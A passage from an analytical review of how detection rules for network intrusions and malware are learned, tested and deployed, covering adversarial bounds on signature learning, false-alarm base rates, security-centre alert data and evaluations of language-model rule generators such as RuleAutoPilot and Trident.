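They assume that the correct signature consists of n strings, all of which must be present. For each string, the attacker creates a set of r candidates that look equally plausible to the learner, but only one is real. The learner therefore has rⁿ possible signatures to choose from. It labels one item at a time as malicious or benign and is told the right answer after each.

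The attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log r mistakes (with logarithms to base 2). The attacker presents an item that is malicious under half of the remaining candidates for one string and benign under the other half. Whichever label the learner chooses, the other may be correct, and the mistake eliminates only half the candidates. Reducing r candidates to one this way takes log r mistakes, and the attacker can do the same for each of the n strings.

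The bounds become much worse when the learner must avoid one kind of error entirely. The last column of the table gives the bounds for ten strings with 16 candidates each.

| Restriction on the learner | Errors an attacker can force | With n = 10 and r = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | n log r | 40 mistakes |
| None, but the learner may choose at random | ½ n log r on average | 20 mistakes |
| No false alarms | n(r − 1) | 150 missed attacks |
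| No missed attacks | rⁿ − 1 | About 1.1 trillion false alarms |

A learner that must never raise a false alarm has to keep requiring every candidate string until it sees an attack without that string, so each missed attack may eliminate only one candidate. A learner that must never miss an attack is worse off, because each benign item may rule out only one of the rⁿ combinations.

Some of the assumptions favour the learner: every label is correct, the learner finds out about every mistake, and the correct signature never changes. Under these conditions the errors eventually stop, and Venkataraman and colleagues note that an existing algorithm, Winnow, comes close to the general bound. Real detection systems often can't learn from the attacks they miss, because nobody notices those attacks.

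The theorem also assumes, in the attacker's favour, that the attacker can create the plausible candidates and choose the order of the items. It gives the number of errors a capable attacker can force, which may be far more than a generator makes when attackers aren't trying to mislead it.

The bound also weakens when attacks look very different from normal traffic. Suppose only five of the ten strings ever appear together in benign traffic, and the learner has to be right only about attacks and the benign traffic that regularly occurs. For a common class of learners, the bound then drops from 40 mistakes to 4. Pattern extraction may therefore work for some attacks, provided few samples are mislabeled.

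### What changes with a language model

String counting ignores what a string means. A language model was trained on descriptions of protocols, compilers and malware, so it may recognise that a protocol version label is useless by itself and that a project folder is incidental. RuleAutoPilot uses this knowledge by instructing the model to avoid rules based only on incidental addresses or ports, and to write one rule covering the features that related connections share.

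Outside knowledge reduces the number of plausible candidates. If a model could correctly dismiss 12 of the 16 candidates for each string in the example, the general bound from the 2008 result would fall from 40 mistakes to 20. But an attacker who knows a model will read the sample can choose incidental features that look meaningful, and a rule built on them could still pass all of RuleAutoPilot's checks.

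Current systems also depend more on the model's general knowledge than older ones would have, because they often start from less evidence. RuleAutoPilot writes its rules from one malware capture, and GRIDAI drafts a new rule from one recorded request. Polygraph's signatures missed everything when it had two samples. With only one sample, the model can't compare samples as the older systems did, so it has to rely on its general knowledge instead.

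RuleAutoPilot still depends on a pool of benign traffic, which it replays to test finished rules and also uses to decide what the model sees. Ur Rehman and colleagues ran 981 harmless files in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and recorded the names, web addresses and other details that kept recurring in their traffic. The system removes connections that match these details from each malware capture before the model reads it. The filter removed 88.8% of the background connections but also 2.0% of the relevant ones, for which the model can't write rules. A pool made in a laboratory should be harder for an attacker to tamper with than a recording of live traffic, but it is less likely to resemble the traffic at any particular site.

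The older work showed how much depends on the labels of the samples, and a match with an existing rule is weak evidence for a label. *Aray* (Valente, Júnior et al., 2026) describes a program that creates files that match YARA rules but contain no malware behaviour, so that companies can test their scanners safely. The program succeeded for 406 of 416 selected public rules and did not attempt the other ten. A match shows that a file contains certain bytes, not that the file is malicious, so a system that collected its malware samples by running existing rules could fill its pool with harmless files.

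Ur Rehman and colleagues exclude attackers who study RuleAutoPilot and design traffic to evade its rules. Their results therefore don't show how well a language model would handle the kind of deliberate deception that defeated Polygraph.

In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues recommend watching the vulnerable program as an attack compromises it, to find out which features of the attack matter. Brumley and colleagues take this approach with their vulnerability-based signatures. A language model could suggest which features an attack needs, and a tester could check the suggestion by removing the other features and seeing whether the attack still works.

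## Why a rule that looks accurate can still flood analysts with false alarms

A rule can describe an attack correctly, catch its variants and almost never fire on harmless traffic, yet still flood analysts with false alarms because attacks are rare. If there are 100,000 harmless events for every attack, a rule that fires on one in every 1,000 harmless events raises about 100 false alarms per attack.

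### Why rare attacks make false alarms common

The base rate is the share of all observed events that are attacks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to show how strongly it limits a detector. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate per event f. Attacks that trigger an alert make up a share b·r of all events, and harmless events that trigger one make up (1 − b)·f. This gives:

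precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose one event in 100,000 is an attack and a rule detects 80% of attacks. Over 10 million events, 100 of them attacks, the results depend almost entirely on f, the share of harmless events that the rule flags.

| False positive rate, per event | Attacks detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | About 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 80 | About 1,000 | 7.4% |
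| 0.001% | 80 | About 100 | 44% |

Better recall barely improves precision. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a rule that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of 1% instead of 0.8%. The narrow rule in the earlier example of 10,000 web requests had a precision of 87%, but only because one request in 100 was an attack. With one attack in 100,000 requests, the same rule would have a precision of about 0.7%.

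Axelsson's example was a small network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. One person could probably check that many, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about the alarms. A year later, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* cited research on operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

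These inputs were assumptions, and the result also depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 meant one false alarm a day, whereas the same rate per record would have meant ten.

False alarms also add up across rules. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) describes a single sensor running more than 65,000 rules. If each of those rules fired wrongly on just one connection in a billion, a network with 10 million connections a day would still produce about 650 false alarms a day. A system that can write thousands of rules may therefore produce too many false alarms even if each rule seems harmless on its own.

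### What a silent test on harmless traffic proves

A benign replay that produces no alerts does put a limit on the false positive rate, and the limit is easy to calculate. If a rule's true rate is p and the n test items are independent, the probability that the rule stays silent on all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

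For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains that surgeons use the same shortcut for complications they have not yet seen. The table applies the bound to a rule with 80% recall and one attack in 100,000 events.

| Harmless items tested, with no alerts | Upper bound on the false positive rate | False alarms per million harmless events at that rate | Precision at that rate |
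|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | About 29,500 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 | 2.6% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 10 | 44% |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. There is good reason to think so for a string as distinctive as the Diezen domain name, but that reason comes from knowing the string, not from the test. A small test can't distinguish such a rule from a bad one, because a rule with a false positive rate of 0.1% would match none of 100 independent items about 90% of the time. A test of 10,000 items would almost certainly expose that rule, but a rule with a rate of 0.01% would still pass 37% of the time, and its precision would be only 7.4%.

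The bound also doesn't apply to items that a repair loop has already used to revise the rule.

Independent observations are harder to get. Suppose the 10,000 harmless items are web requests from 20 computers, and whether the rule fires depends only on which programs a computer runs. The test then contains 20 independent observations instead of 10,000. Even if the rule never fires in the test, up to 14% of computers could still run a program that would trigger it.

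Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, describe an Emerging Threats rule that looks for the default name that programs written in Go give when they request a web page. Some malware keeps this default, and so does some ordinary software. The rule fires on every such request, so a single harmless program can produce a flood of alerts at one site while a site without that program gets none.

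False alarms also cluster in time. Vermeer and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 of the noisiest rules at a security company and found that 28% had been quiet until a single event made them fire, in some cases thousands of times in a day. Testing these rules on traffic from any of the quiet days would not have revealed the problem.

More recordings from the same place don't solve this. In *Alert Alchemy*, by Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), staff at one company recall a vendor's rule that fired on any use of SMB1, an old file-sharing protocol that attackers can exploit. Many businesses still relied on SMB1 for ordinary work. One of the staff said that when the company loaded the rule, "it broke everything." The same rule would have raised no false alarms in a test on a million connections from a business that had already retired SMB1.

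Axelsson had a similar worry about the most ambitious evaluation of intrusion detectors at the time, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. When the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks, detection rates fell sharply, but false alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but left the background traffic unchanged, so nothing new could trigger a false alarm. US export restrictions on the data prevented him from checking.

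### How rules behave in a working security centre

Alerts usually go to a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's systems or those of paying clients. Vermeer and colleagues worked with a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. They tracked about 130,000 rules in four collections, three from vendors and one the company wrote itself, and linked them to alerts from mid-2009 to mid-2018.

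| | Alerts | Rules behind them |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 62.3 million | 19,744 |
| Alerts that analysts investigated as part of an incident | 735,262 (1.2%) | 6,720 |
| Alerts in incidents that posed a risk to the client | 157,388 (0.3%) | 2,618 |
| Alerts in incidents where the attack succeeded | 734 | 80 |

In the collection, 672 rules, about 0.5% of the total, produced 80% of the alerts, and analysts investigated alerts from only 89 of those rules. About 85% of the collection never fired. The share of silent rules is therefore a poor guide to workload, because a few noisy rules can overwhelm analysts even when almost all the others are silent.

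The same data can make rules look precise. Vermeer and colleagues report an average precision per rule of 0.65 to 0.68 for the vendors' collections and 0.74 for the company's own rules. But they calculated these figures from incidents, after analysts had set aside almost 99% of the alerts. The incident figures also don't fully agree with each other, because 16% of incidents are reported as false positives but only 46% are counted as true positives, and the remainder is far more than 16%. The alert counts are safer evidence, although some of the alerts that nobody investigated may have been real attacks.

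Experienced people wrote these rules, but many still failed in testing, and the company deleted 26% of the rules in its test environment before they reached clients. Among rules that reached clients and led to incidents, those with at least one false positive incident received about twice as many changes to their matching conditions as those with none. In a sample of 50 changes to the company's own rules, 36% made a rule more specific and 10% made one more general. Complaints about noise therefore tend to make rules narrower, which makes them miss variants.

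In 2023, Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals who write or manage rules at nine organisations. All 17 judged a rule by the number of alerts it raised, and 16 by its false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, perhaps because a missed attack, unlike a flood of alerts, may never be noticed.

One company in the study tries new rules on the traffic of several of its largest customers and takes a lack of alerts as a sign that a rule is well written. It expects few alerts because the attack a rule targets may not occur during the trial. This is a much better test for floods of false alarms than a few laboratory recordings, but a rule that could never fire would also pass.

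How precise a rule must be depends on the team's workload, the severity of the threat and whether alerts trigger automatic blocking. One analyst said their team could process around 300 alerts a day and already received almost exactly that many, so even a modest increase would be too much. Another interviewee would accept a rule that was wrong half the time if the threat was severe enough. Organisations that block traffic automatically can tolerate fewer false alarms, because each one cuts off a legitimate connection.

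### Alerts that are correct but useless

Some of the alerts that analysts complain about aren't mistakes by the rule. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven security centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The figure in the title is one interviewee's estimate. An earlier interview study had found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem, and Alahmadi and colleagues wanted to understand the contradiction.

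People were using the term "false alarm" for different things. One analyst described a customer who sold a folding "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data. Each sale set off an alert for an attack on the database. This is a false alarm in the strict sense, because the activity only resembled what the rule was meant to find. The same analyst complained about rules that detect outdated versions of Java. Those rules were right every time, but many companies kept old versions for business reasons. Alahmadi and colleagues call this a benign trigger, and their interviewees attributed most of the noise to it.

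Failed attacks, such as an exploit sent to an already patched machine, are a third source of noise. The rule correctly detects hostile activity, but the analyst has nothing to repair. One rule covered the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web application platform. The security centre told Teuwen and Zambon that most of the rule's unwanted alerts concerned servers that didn't run ColdFusion.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted 14.4 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre into these categories, with help from the centre's analysts. The alerts dated from December 2020 to July 2022.

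| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A few ordinary causes accounted for most of the benign triggers. Security testers hired by the centre set off about 2.7 million alerts, and logging failures in the monitoring tool produced another 2.6 million. A further 1.4 million came from websites that the centre hosted under other organisations' domain names, which can also be a sign of a hacked server. Only people who knew the centre could recognise these alerts as harmless.

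The percentages come from a single research network that was unusually open to outsiders and used the monitoring program Zeek with custom rules, so they won't apply to an ordinary company. The unknown alerts could include both strict false alarms and attacks that nobody noticed. Still, at least three quarters of the alerts were not caused by a rule matching the wrong thing.

Failed attacks make detection rules harder to test. A collection of harmless recordings does not include them, so testing a rule on it cannot show whether the rule fires on them. A collection of attack recordings may include them, but there an alert counts as a success. A rule that fires on every hopeless probe from the internet can therefore score perfectly on both collections and then fire all day in use. Its precision in use is high if every attempt counts as an attack, but close to zero if only break-ins do.

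Some failed attacks do deserve attention. Teuwen and Zambon point out that an unsuccessful attempt from inside the network may mean an attacker already controls a machine there. Automation can also reduce analysts' workload. At the supercomputing centre, a router handled 45% of the alerts without human involvement, mainly by blocking the addresses behind them, but nearly 14,000 a day remained.

### Which design choices create the noise

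Teuwen and Zambon looked for the features of a rule that cause unnecessary work. They used 390 days of data from a security centre on two of its customers, a large educational institution and an IT company. About 30 million alerts led to 42 reported incidents. The centre counted an incident only when at least one step of an attack had succeeded, so alerts about failed attacks counted as unnecessary work.

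Researchers labelled 182 rules by hand, sorted them into six groups by the kind of threat they detect, and used regression to estimate how each design choice affected the number of unneeded alerts per day.

| Design choice | Rules compared | Estimated effect on unneeded alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Match the malicious act itself instead of an indirect sign of it | 81 rules for attacks on public-facing software | 78% fewer |
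| Fire only if the attack appears to have succeeded | 9 rules for Log4j, a serious flaw disclosed in 2021 | 36% fewer |
| Limit repeated alerts about the same activity | The same 9 rules | 99% fewer |
| Match a general feature that similar threats share | Three of the six groups | 0.8 to 1.9 more per rule per day |

The last row shows that broadening a rule can add to analysts' workload. Another way of broadening a rule, letting the matched text appear in more than one position, had no significant effect on workload. A writer who knows which part of the rule to loosen may therefore be able to protect against some variants with little extra work for analysts.

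Several of these estimates are shaky because nine rules is a very small sample and the regression fitted poorly in three of the six groups, including the one behind the 78% figure. The 99% figure also needs careful reading, because limiting repeated alerts doesn't make a rule better at telling attacks from harmless traffic. It saves analysts time by showing them one alert where there might have been thousands.

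A live trial supports the general conclusion. One of the centre's senior analysts rewrote a set of its noisy rules according to these principles, and the centre ran both versions for 27 days. The new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts, a reduction of 98%. On CIC-IDS2017, a standard public dataset, they still detected every type of successful attack that the old ones had. By design, they no longer fired on a failed password-guessing attack. It is less certain whether they would catch as many real intrusions, because the trial did not measure missed attacks on the live network.

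### What small benign tests will let through

Each of the original rules in the same trial had been causing at least one false positive a day at the security centre, and together they raised roughly 170,000 alerts in the 27 days. They raised only two on the benign part of the public CIC-IDS2017 dataset. Some of the difference comes from scans and failed attacks, which the benign data excludes, and the live network was also much busier. But anyone who tested these rules only on the public data would have had little reason to reject them.

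Language-model systems that check their rules on small benign collections should have the same problem. If such a system wrote 1,000 rules, each with a false positive rate of 0.1% per event, about 905 would pass a test on 100 independent harmless events. If one event in 100,000 were an attack, fewer than one in a hundred alerts from those rules would be real. Synthetic traffic is likely to be worse than a recording of the same size, because it includes only the harmless behaviour its creator thought of. Generating more of it would make the test larger without adding what the creator missed, such as a backup program or a customer who sells folding tables.

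Small or synthetic benign tests are therefore likely to pass many rules that are unusable in deployment. Most rules built on a distinctive string, such as a malware domain, should still work in deployment. The rules that fail should mostly be those that match indirect signs, common software or attempts that rarely succeed, and just a few of them would produce enough alerts to fill an analyst's day.

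## What running a rule on real data shows

Running a rule on recorded data can reveal faults that are hard to see by reading it, even when the test is too small to catch every noisy rule. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge programs from reports of their behaviour in a sandbox. The model wrongly labelled 44 of 500 harmless programs as malware. One of these was a signed program that it misjudged partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers had the model turn this suspicion into a rule and ran it on 7,006 harmless programs, where it fired on 158 (2.3%). The suspicion was reasonable, but the run was needed to measure how common the behaviour was among harmless programs.

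RuleAutoPilot gives the most detailed measurements of such execution checks. Ur Rehman and colleagues turned on its three checks (loading, malware replay and benign replay) one at a time and scored the rules at each stage.

The researchers tested rules written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 1,296 captures from 192 malware families. For each capture, they compared the flows flagged by the model's rules with those flagged by the expert-written Emerging Threats Open rules. Precision here is the share of the model's flagged flows that the expert rules also flag, and recall is the share of the expert rules' flagged flows that the model's rules also flag. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. A capture for which the system produced no rule scores zero.

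| Checks switched on | Average recall | Average F1 | Benign captures with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Load | 0.549 | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Load and malware replay | 0.679 | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| Load, malware replay and benign replay | 0.680 | 0.539 | 0.006% |

The load check barely changed the F1 score. Replaying the malware produced most of the improvement but also raised the false positive rate. The benign replay then removed nearly all the false positives.

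Other papers describe the same sequence, but a description doesn't show that the checks were part of the evaluation. *GenTI* (Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) describes a process that loads each rule, tests it on known attack samples and replays benign traffic to reject noisy rules. But Ur Rehman and colleagues list GenTI among the systems scored by text similarity or a model judge instead of by running the rules.

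### Whether the rule loads

The load check finds syntax errors. RuleAutoPilot's repair guide lists 25 kinds, including field names borrowed from tshark (a separate packet analyser) and modifiers with nothing to modify. These are the least dangerous faults a rule can have, because the engine reports them immediately and a rule that doesn't load can't raise false alarms. Correcting them raised the average F1 score by only 0.013.

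A rule that loads may still inspect the wrong port or protocol. The engine can't detect this because it isn't told what the author meant to find. Di Filippo and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often this happens. Up to about 90% of the rules written by the largest models they tested had valid syntax, but the ten experts mentioned earlier judged only 37.5% of a sample correct and deployable.

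The experts objected to details that no syntax check covers. One rule checked port 22, although the software it protected ran on port 2222. Another looked for an old version of the SMB file-sharing protocol on a UDP port, although that version runs over TCP. A third inspected SMB traffic, but its alert message described an attack on SSH, a remote login service. Replaying a suitable attack should expose the first two faults, because the rules wouldn't fire. The wrong message could pass every execution check, because the engine ignores the message text when it matches traffic. An analyst who received the alert would first investigate the wrong service.

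The 37.5% figure is rough because the researchers contacted 137 people but based the analysis on only ten, four of whom had about a year of experience. The published numbers imply that each expert judged four rules, which would make 37.5% equal to 15 favourable verdicts out of 40. The four most experienced participants were slightly harsher, rejecting the rules in 11 of their 16 verdicts. When asked whether they would deploy a rule exactly as written, the experts answered "no" more than 70% of the time.

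The choice of rules could have biased the result in either direction. All the rules came from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which ranked highest in a group of open-weight models released by early 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But the researchers removed rules with hallucinations or bad explanations before the experts saw them, so the model's unfiltered output was probably worse than the sample.

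The experts also judged the rules by reading them. In the last scenario, one expert approved of how a rule counted repeated events, but another doubted that the counting would work. Running the rule on suitable traffic could have settled the question. One of the most experienced participants asked for a tool that would test each rule against sample attack captures.

The same study shows that syntax can improve while content gets worse. When the researchers added exploit code to the model's input, the average share of valid rules rose from 67% to 75%. But the share of rules with invented details, such as an address that didn't exist on the network or an unrelated vulnerability, rose from 2.8% to 12.9%, an increase that a team tracking only load errors would have missed.

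### Whether the rule fires on its source sample

Replaying the source sample exposes rules that load but can't detect the attack they were written for. A rule may reverse the traffic direction or search for a string that never appears. Such faults are common in model-written rules. Yamamoto and Katsurai (2026), in *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules*, ran three earlier language-model systems, including GRIDAI, on 281 web attacks. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the systems wrote rules for most attacks, but many never fired because they contained the wrong string or searched the wrong part of the request.

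In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, a demonstration by the security company LimaCharlie, Botelho (2026) had Anthropic's Claude examine a malware file without running it and write eight detection rules from what it found. Claude then set up an isolated Windows machine in the cloud and ran the malware there. Four rules didn't fire. After Claude investigated and revised the rules, all eight fired on the same malware. The cloud machine cost about 36 cents.

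This was a vendor's demonstration on one sample, and repeated runs with the same prompts never gave identical output. Still, the first run is more informative than the second. In the first run, the rules relied on Claude's predictions of the malware's behaviour, and half of them failed. Before the second, Claude could study what the malware did and adjust the rules to match. The eight successes out of eight in that run therefore show that the revisions worked for this file, but not that the rules would catch the malware's next version.

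In RuleAutoPilot, the malware replay accounts for 0.081 of the total F1 gain of 0.096. Ur Rehman and colleagues attribute this to discarding rules that never fire, but that can't raise recall, because those rules weren't catching anything. The system also repaired 73 of the 119 rules listed as failing to fire, which can raise recall. However, 73 repairs seem too few to explain the rise in average recall from 0.549 to 0.679, which is equivalent to about 168 captures going from no detection to complete detection. Some of the gain may come from automatic corrections that the paper counts elsewhere, or from how it averages the scores.

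The repairs probably also explain why the false positive rate rose from 0.091% to 0.128% at this stage. A rule that matches nothing raises no false alarms. To make such a rule fire, RuleAutoPilot's repair guide recommends changes such as replacing a long string with a shorter one, or removing a condition that requires several matches before an alert. These changes help the rule match the malware, but they also let it match more harmless traffic. If the loop had stopped after the malware replay, its rules would have agreed better with the experts' than before the replay, but raised about 40% more false alarms.

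For 95 of the 1,296 captures, RuleAutoPilot's valid rules matched none of the flows that the expert rules flagged. Some of these RuleAutoPilot rules probably fired on their source samples by matching background traffic, though others may have found different signs of the malware.

The weakness of the firing check is clearer with encrypted traffic, where rules passed it more often but agreed much less with the expert rules. Encryption hides the content of a connection, so a rule has to rely on what remains visible, such as the name of the server. In the 76 captures with mostly encrypted traffic, 96.9% of the rules fired on their source, and their average F1 score against the expert rules was 0.355. In captures with mostly unencrypted traffic, the figures were 91.1% and 0.614.

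The harmless files that Aray built to match YARA rules show the same gap in rules for files. The 406 rules that matched them aren't necessarily bad, since real programs may never contain the same strings by chance. But as Valente and colleagues point out, a match shows only that some file can meet the rule's condition. Someone still has to show that the condition is related to the malware.

Aray's files are designed to be harmless, but the researchers did not prove that every file is. They scanned the files but didn't run them all.

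### Whether the rule stays silent on harmless data

Benign replay catches rules that match ordinary activity, including some that repair has made too broad. RuleAutoPilot replays each rule on 600 harmless captures. This cut the false positive rate by about 95%, from 0.128% to 0.006%, and hardly changed the F1 score.

Very few rules seem to have caused the false alarms. Of the 247 rules that the system tried to repair, only three had first failed because they fired on benign traffic, and the system fixed one of them. Others may have become noisy during an earlier repair. Similarly, in working security centres, a small number of rules produce most of the alerts.

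Benign replay made more difference when the model's input was noisier. In a smaller test on 100 captures, the researchers turned off the filter that removes background traffic before the model reads a capture. Benign replay then reduced gpt-oss-120b's false positive rate from 2.09% to 0.05%. The rate for OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 stayed close to zero throughout, so rules written by a stronger model may need this check less, at least for the kinds of harmless traffic in the collection.

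The 0.006% figure is the average share of benign captures that set off the rules written for one malware capture. But a security team would run all 1,296 sets of rules together. If each false alarm fell on a different capture, about 8% of benign captures would raise an alert. The true figure could be much lower, because several sets may fire on the same capture.

An appendix gives a rate of 0.08% for the same configuration, calculated by pooling the counts instead of averaging over captures. The two methods should give the same rate if every set of rules was run on the same benign captures, but the rates differ by a factor of more than ten, and the paper doesn't explain why.

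The benign test data is also not fully independent. The researchers measured the final rate on 200 captures that the replay hadn't used, but those captures came from the same collection of 981 that they used to build the background filter. The captures had therefore already helped determine which traffic the model would never see. Even for a rule that needed no repair, no alerts on 600 independent captures would still be consistent with a false positive rate as high as about 0.5%, by the bound given earlier.

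A separate test used 191 harmless captures from another source to see whether the system would write rules when there was nothing to detect. The system wrote only one rule, for a connection that used TLS 1.0, an outdated form of encryption. This is good evidence that the system doesn't invent malware in harmless traffic, but the test doesn't measure how often rules written from real malware would fire on those captures.

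Rules can pass a test on benign traffic and still be noisy. Ur Rehman and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, 200 of the malware captures and a script for running its rules on them, then removed any rule that fired on the 600 benign captures. With Claude Opus 5, the agent reached a recall of 0.967, but its remaining rules flagged about 11 times as many flows in the malware captures as the expert rules did. RuleAutoPilot with the same model had a lower recall, 0.830, but flagged only 1.5 times as many flows as the expert rules and had a slightly better F1 score than Claude Code, 0.656 against 0.623.

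The extra flows may include malicious traffic that the expert rules missed, or background traffic that was absent from the benign collection. The score doesn't show which. A few captures with very many flows could also account for much of the excess, because the researchers added up the flows across all captures.

*Trident* directly measures how false alarms accumulate. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from sandbox reports on 4,307 malware samples. Saul and colleagues kept the 8,648 that compiled, matched their own source sample, flagged none of the 7,006 harmless programs, and met limits on errors and running time. Applied together to programs from later months, these rules caught 94.2% of the malware but flagged 1.6% of the harmless programs.

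That result doesn't require any rule to be very noisy. If the false alarms didn't overlap, each rule would need to average only one per 540,000 harmless programs, a rate too low to measure in a test on 7,006 programs. The researchers reduced the combined rate to 0.24% by treating a program as malicious outright only when it matched more than six groups of similar rules. For programs with fewer matches, they asked the model for a verdict. Recall stayed at 93.6%. Combining evidence from several rules worked much better here than trusting each rule that had passed its own test.

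### How close the rules come to expert ones

A rule can pass every check by matching details specific to its source capture. To test for this, Ur Rehman and colleagues ran the rules from each capture on every other capture with a family label. They did the same with the expert rules that had fired on the same source capture.

| Captures used for the replay | Rules | Captures with an alert | Precision | Recall | F1 |
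|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same malware family | Expert | 55% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Same malware family | Model | 58% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Other families | Expert | 7% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Other families | Model | 9% | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The model's rules had recall close to that of the expert rules within the same family, whereas rules that had merely memorised their captures would have caught almost nothing elsewhere. Most of the difference in F1 comes from precision. The expert rules automatically have perfect precision, because the test defines a correct alert as one that some expert rule raises.

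The average depends heavily on one malware family, AsyncRAT, a tool for controlling infected computers remotely. It accounts for 271 of the captures, and by a rough count, three quarters of the same-family comparisons pair one AsyncRAT capture with another. The researchers pooled all the comparisons, so the result for a typical family could be quite different. They also left out 207 of the 1,281 captures with a family label because the system had written no valid rules for them.

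A more basic limit is that the reference is an existing human ruleset, Emerging Threats Open. A generated rule that detects the malware by a different but equally valid sign loses points, and a rule that improves on the experts' gets no credit for the improvement. An F1 score of 0.539 therefore measures agreement with that ruleset, not the share of malware detected. The researchers say that only alert data from a live deployment could show whether this agreement reflects real detection quality.

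The choice of reference also affects which malware the test includes. Every malware capture in the collection sets off at least one Emerging Threats rule, so the test leaves out malware that no existing rule detects. A system like RuleAutoPilot would be most useful for that malware, which may also be harder to write rules for.

The model doesn't seem to have succeeded by remembering published rules. Of the 1,296 captures, 1,116 date from after June 2024, when gpt-oss-120b's training data ends. The average F1 score on these later captures was 0.533, almost the same as for the whole collection. They set off 480 different expert rules, 214 of which also appeared after that date.

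Because the study excludes attackers who adapt to the rules, the same-family score reflects only the ordinary differences between samples.

### Using failures to guide the writing

RuleAutoPilot writes a complete rule and then tests it. Yamamoto and Katsurai start testing earlier, while the model is still working out what distinguishes an attack from normal use. Their method uses counterexamples, which are cases that show a proposed answer to be wrong:

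1. The model reads one recorded web attack and picks the parameter, or input field, that the attacker probably used.
2. It writes a short test in Python that should accept the attack's value for that parameter and reject typical harmless values.
3. A checking program tries the attack and the harmless values on a mock server, a simple imitation of the device under attack.
4. If a check fails, the model receives the counterexample and a diagnosis, then tries again, up to 13 times.
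5. If all the checks pass, an ordinary program without a language model writes the Suricata rule.

The mock server has to respond to the attack, change its behaviour when the parameter changes, and log that it processed the parameter. These requirements could expose a poor choice of parameter, but the language model also writes the mock server, so they depend on how accurately the model reproduces the device.

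The researchers tested the method three times on each of 281 known vulnerabilities in internet-connected devices and network equipment. The finished rules detected 81.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on 281 harmless communications. Nearly all the misses were attacks for which the method refused to produce a rule. GRIDAI, running on the same small model, detected 69.5% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 0.5% of the harmless communications. Another language-model system raised no false alarms but detected 14.7% of the attacks.

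Removing the feedback loop cut the detection rate from 81.5% to 41.3%. Keeping the loop but removing the diagnosis of each failure gave 57.8%, so the model benefited from learning why an attempt had failed. The false positive rate stayed at zero in every version. The harmless examples therefore helped the model find a usable rule, but the loop wasn't needed to prevent false positives on this test. Yamamoto and Katsurai attribute the zero rate to the narrow form of the finished rules, each of which checks only one web address path and one parameter.

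The loop also tests and refines a Python test, not the Suricata rule that a team would deploy. The program builds that rule from the original request, the chosen parameter and the value that the attacker sent, without using the Python test. Valente and colleagues had a problem with a similar substitution when they simplified YARA rules before creating files to match them. Two files matched the simplified rule but not the original, and they discovered this only when they scanned with the original. Yamamoto and Katsurai did run the finished rules in Suricata to score them, but a team using their method would have to repeat that step for each new rule.

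With no alerts on 281 independent harmless communications, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. The test traffic came from real devices, but the researchers drew it from one of the two datasets that supplied the harmless examples. They excluded the test items from those examples, though some values may appear in both.

The detection rate was measured on the same attack requests that the model used to write the rules. Yamamoto and Katsurai state this, describe the 81.5% as a measure of success in generating rules, and call for future tests with several variants of each attack. Their method particularly needs such tests because each rule includes conditions taken from the value in one observed attack. A request that exploits the same parameter with a different value might not match.

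## Why a writer and its checker tend to make the same mistakes

Testing a rule on recordings of attacks and harmless traffic takes work because the recordings have to be collected, and it doesn't reveal faults that have no effect on whether the rule fires, such as a misleading alert message. Having a language model read the rule and look for mistakes takes less work. This helps less when the checker misses more faults, and it may miss more when it shares the writer's misunderstandings.

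### What a check leaves behind

Suppose that a share f of draft rules are faulty. The checker passes a faulty rule with probability m and a good rule with probability g. Faulty rules that pass make up fm of all drafts, and good rules that pass make up (1 − f)g, so:

faulty share of accepted rules = fm / (fm + (1 − f)g)

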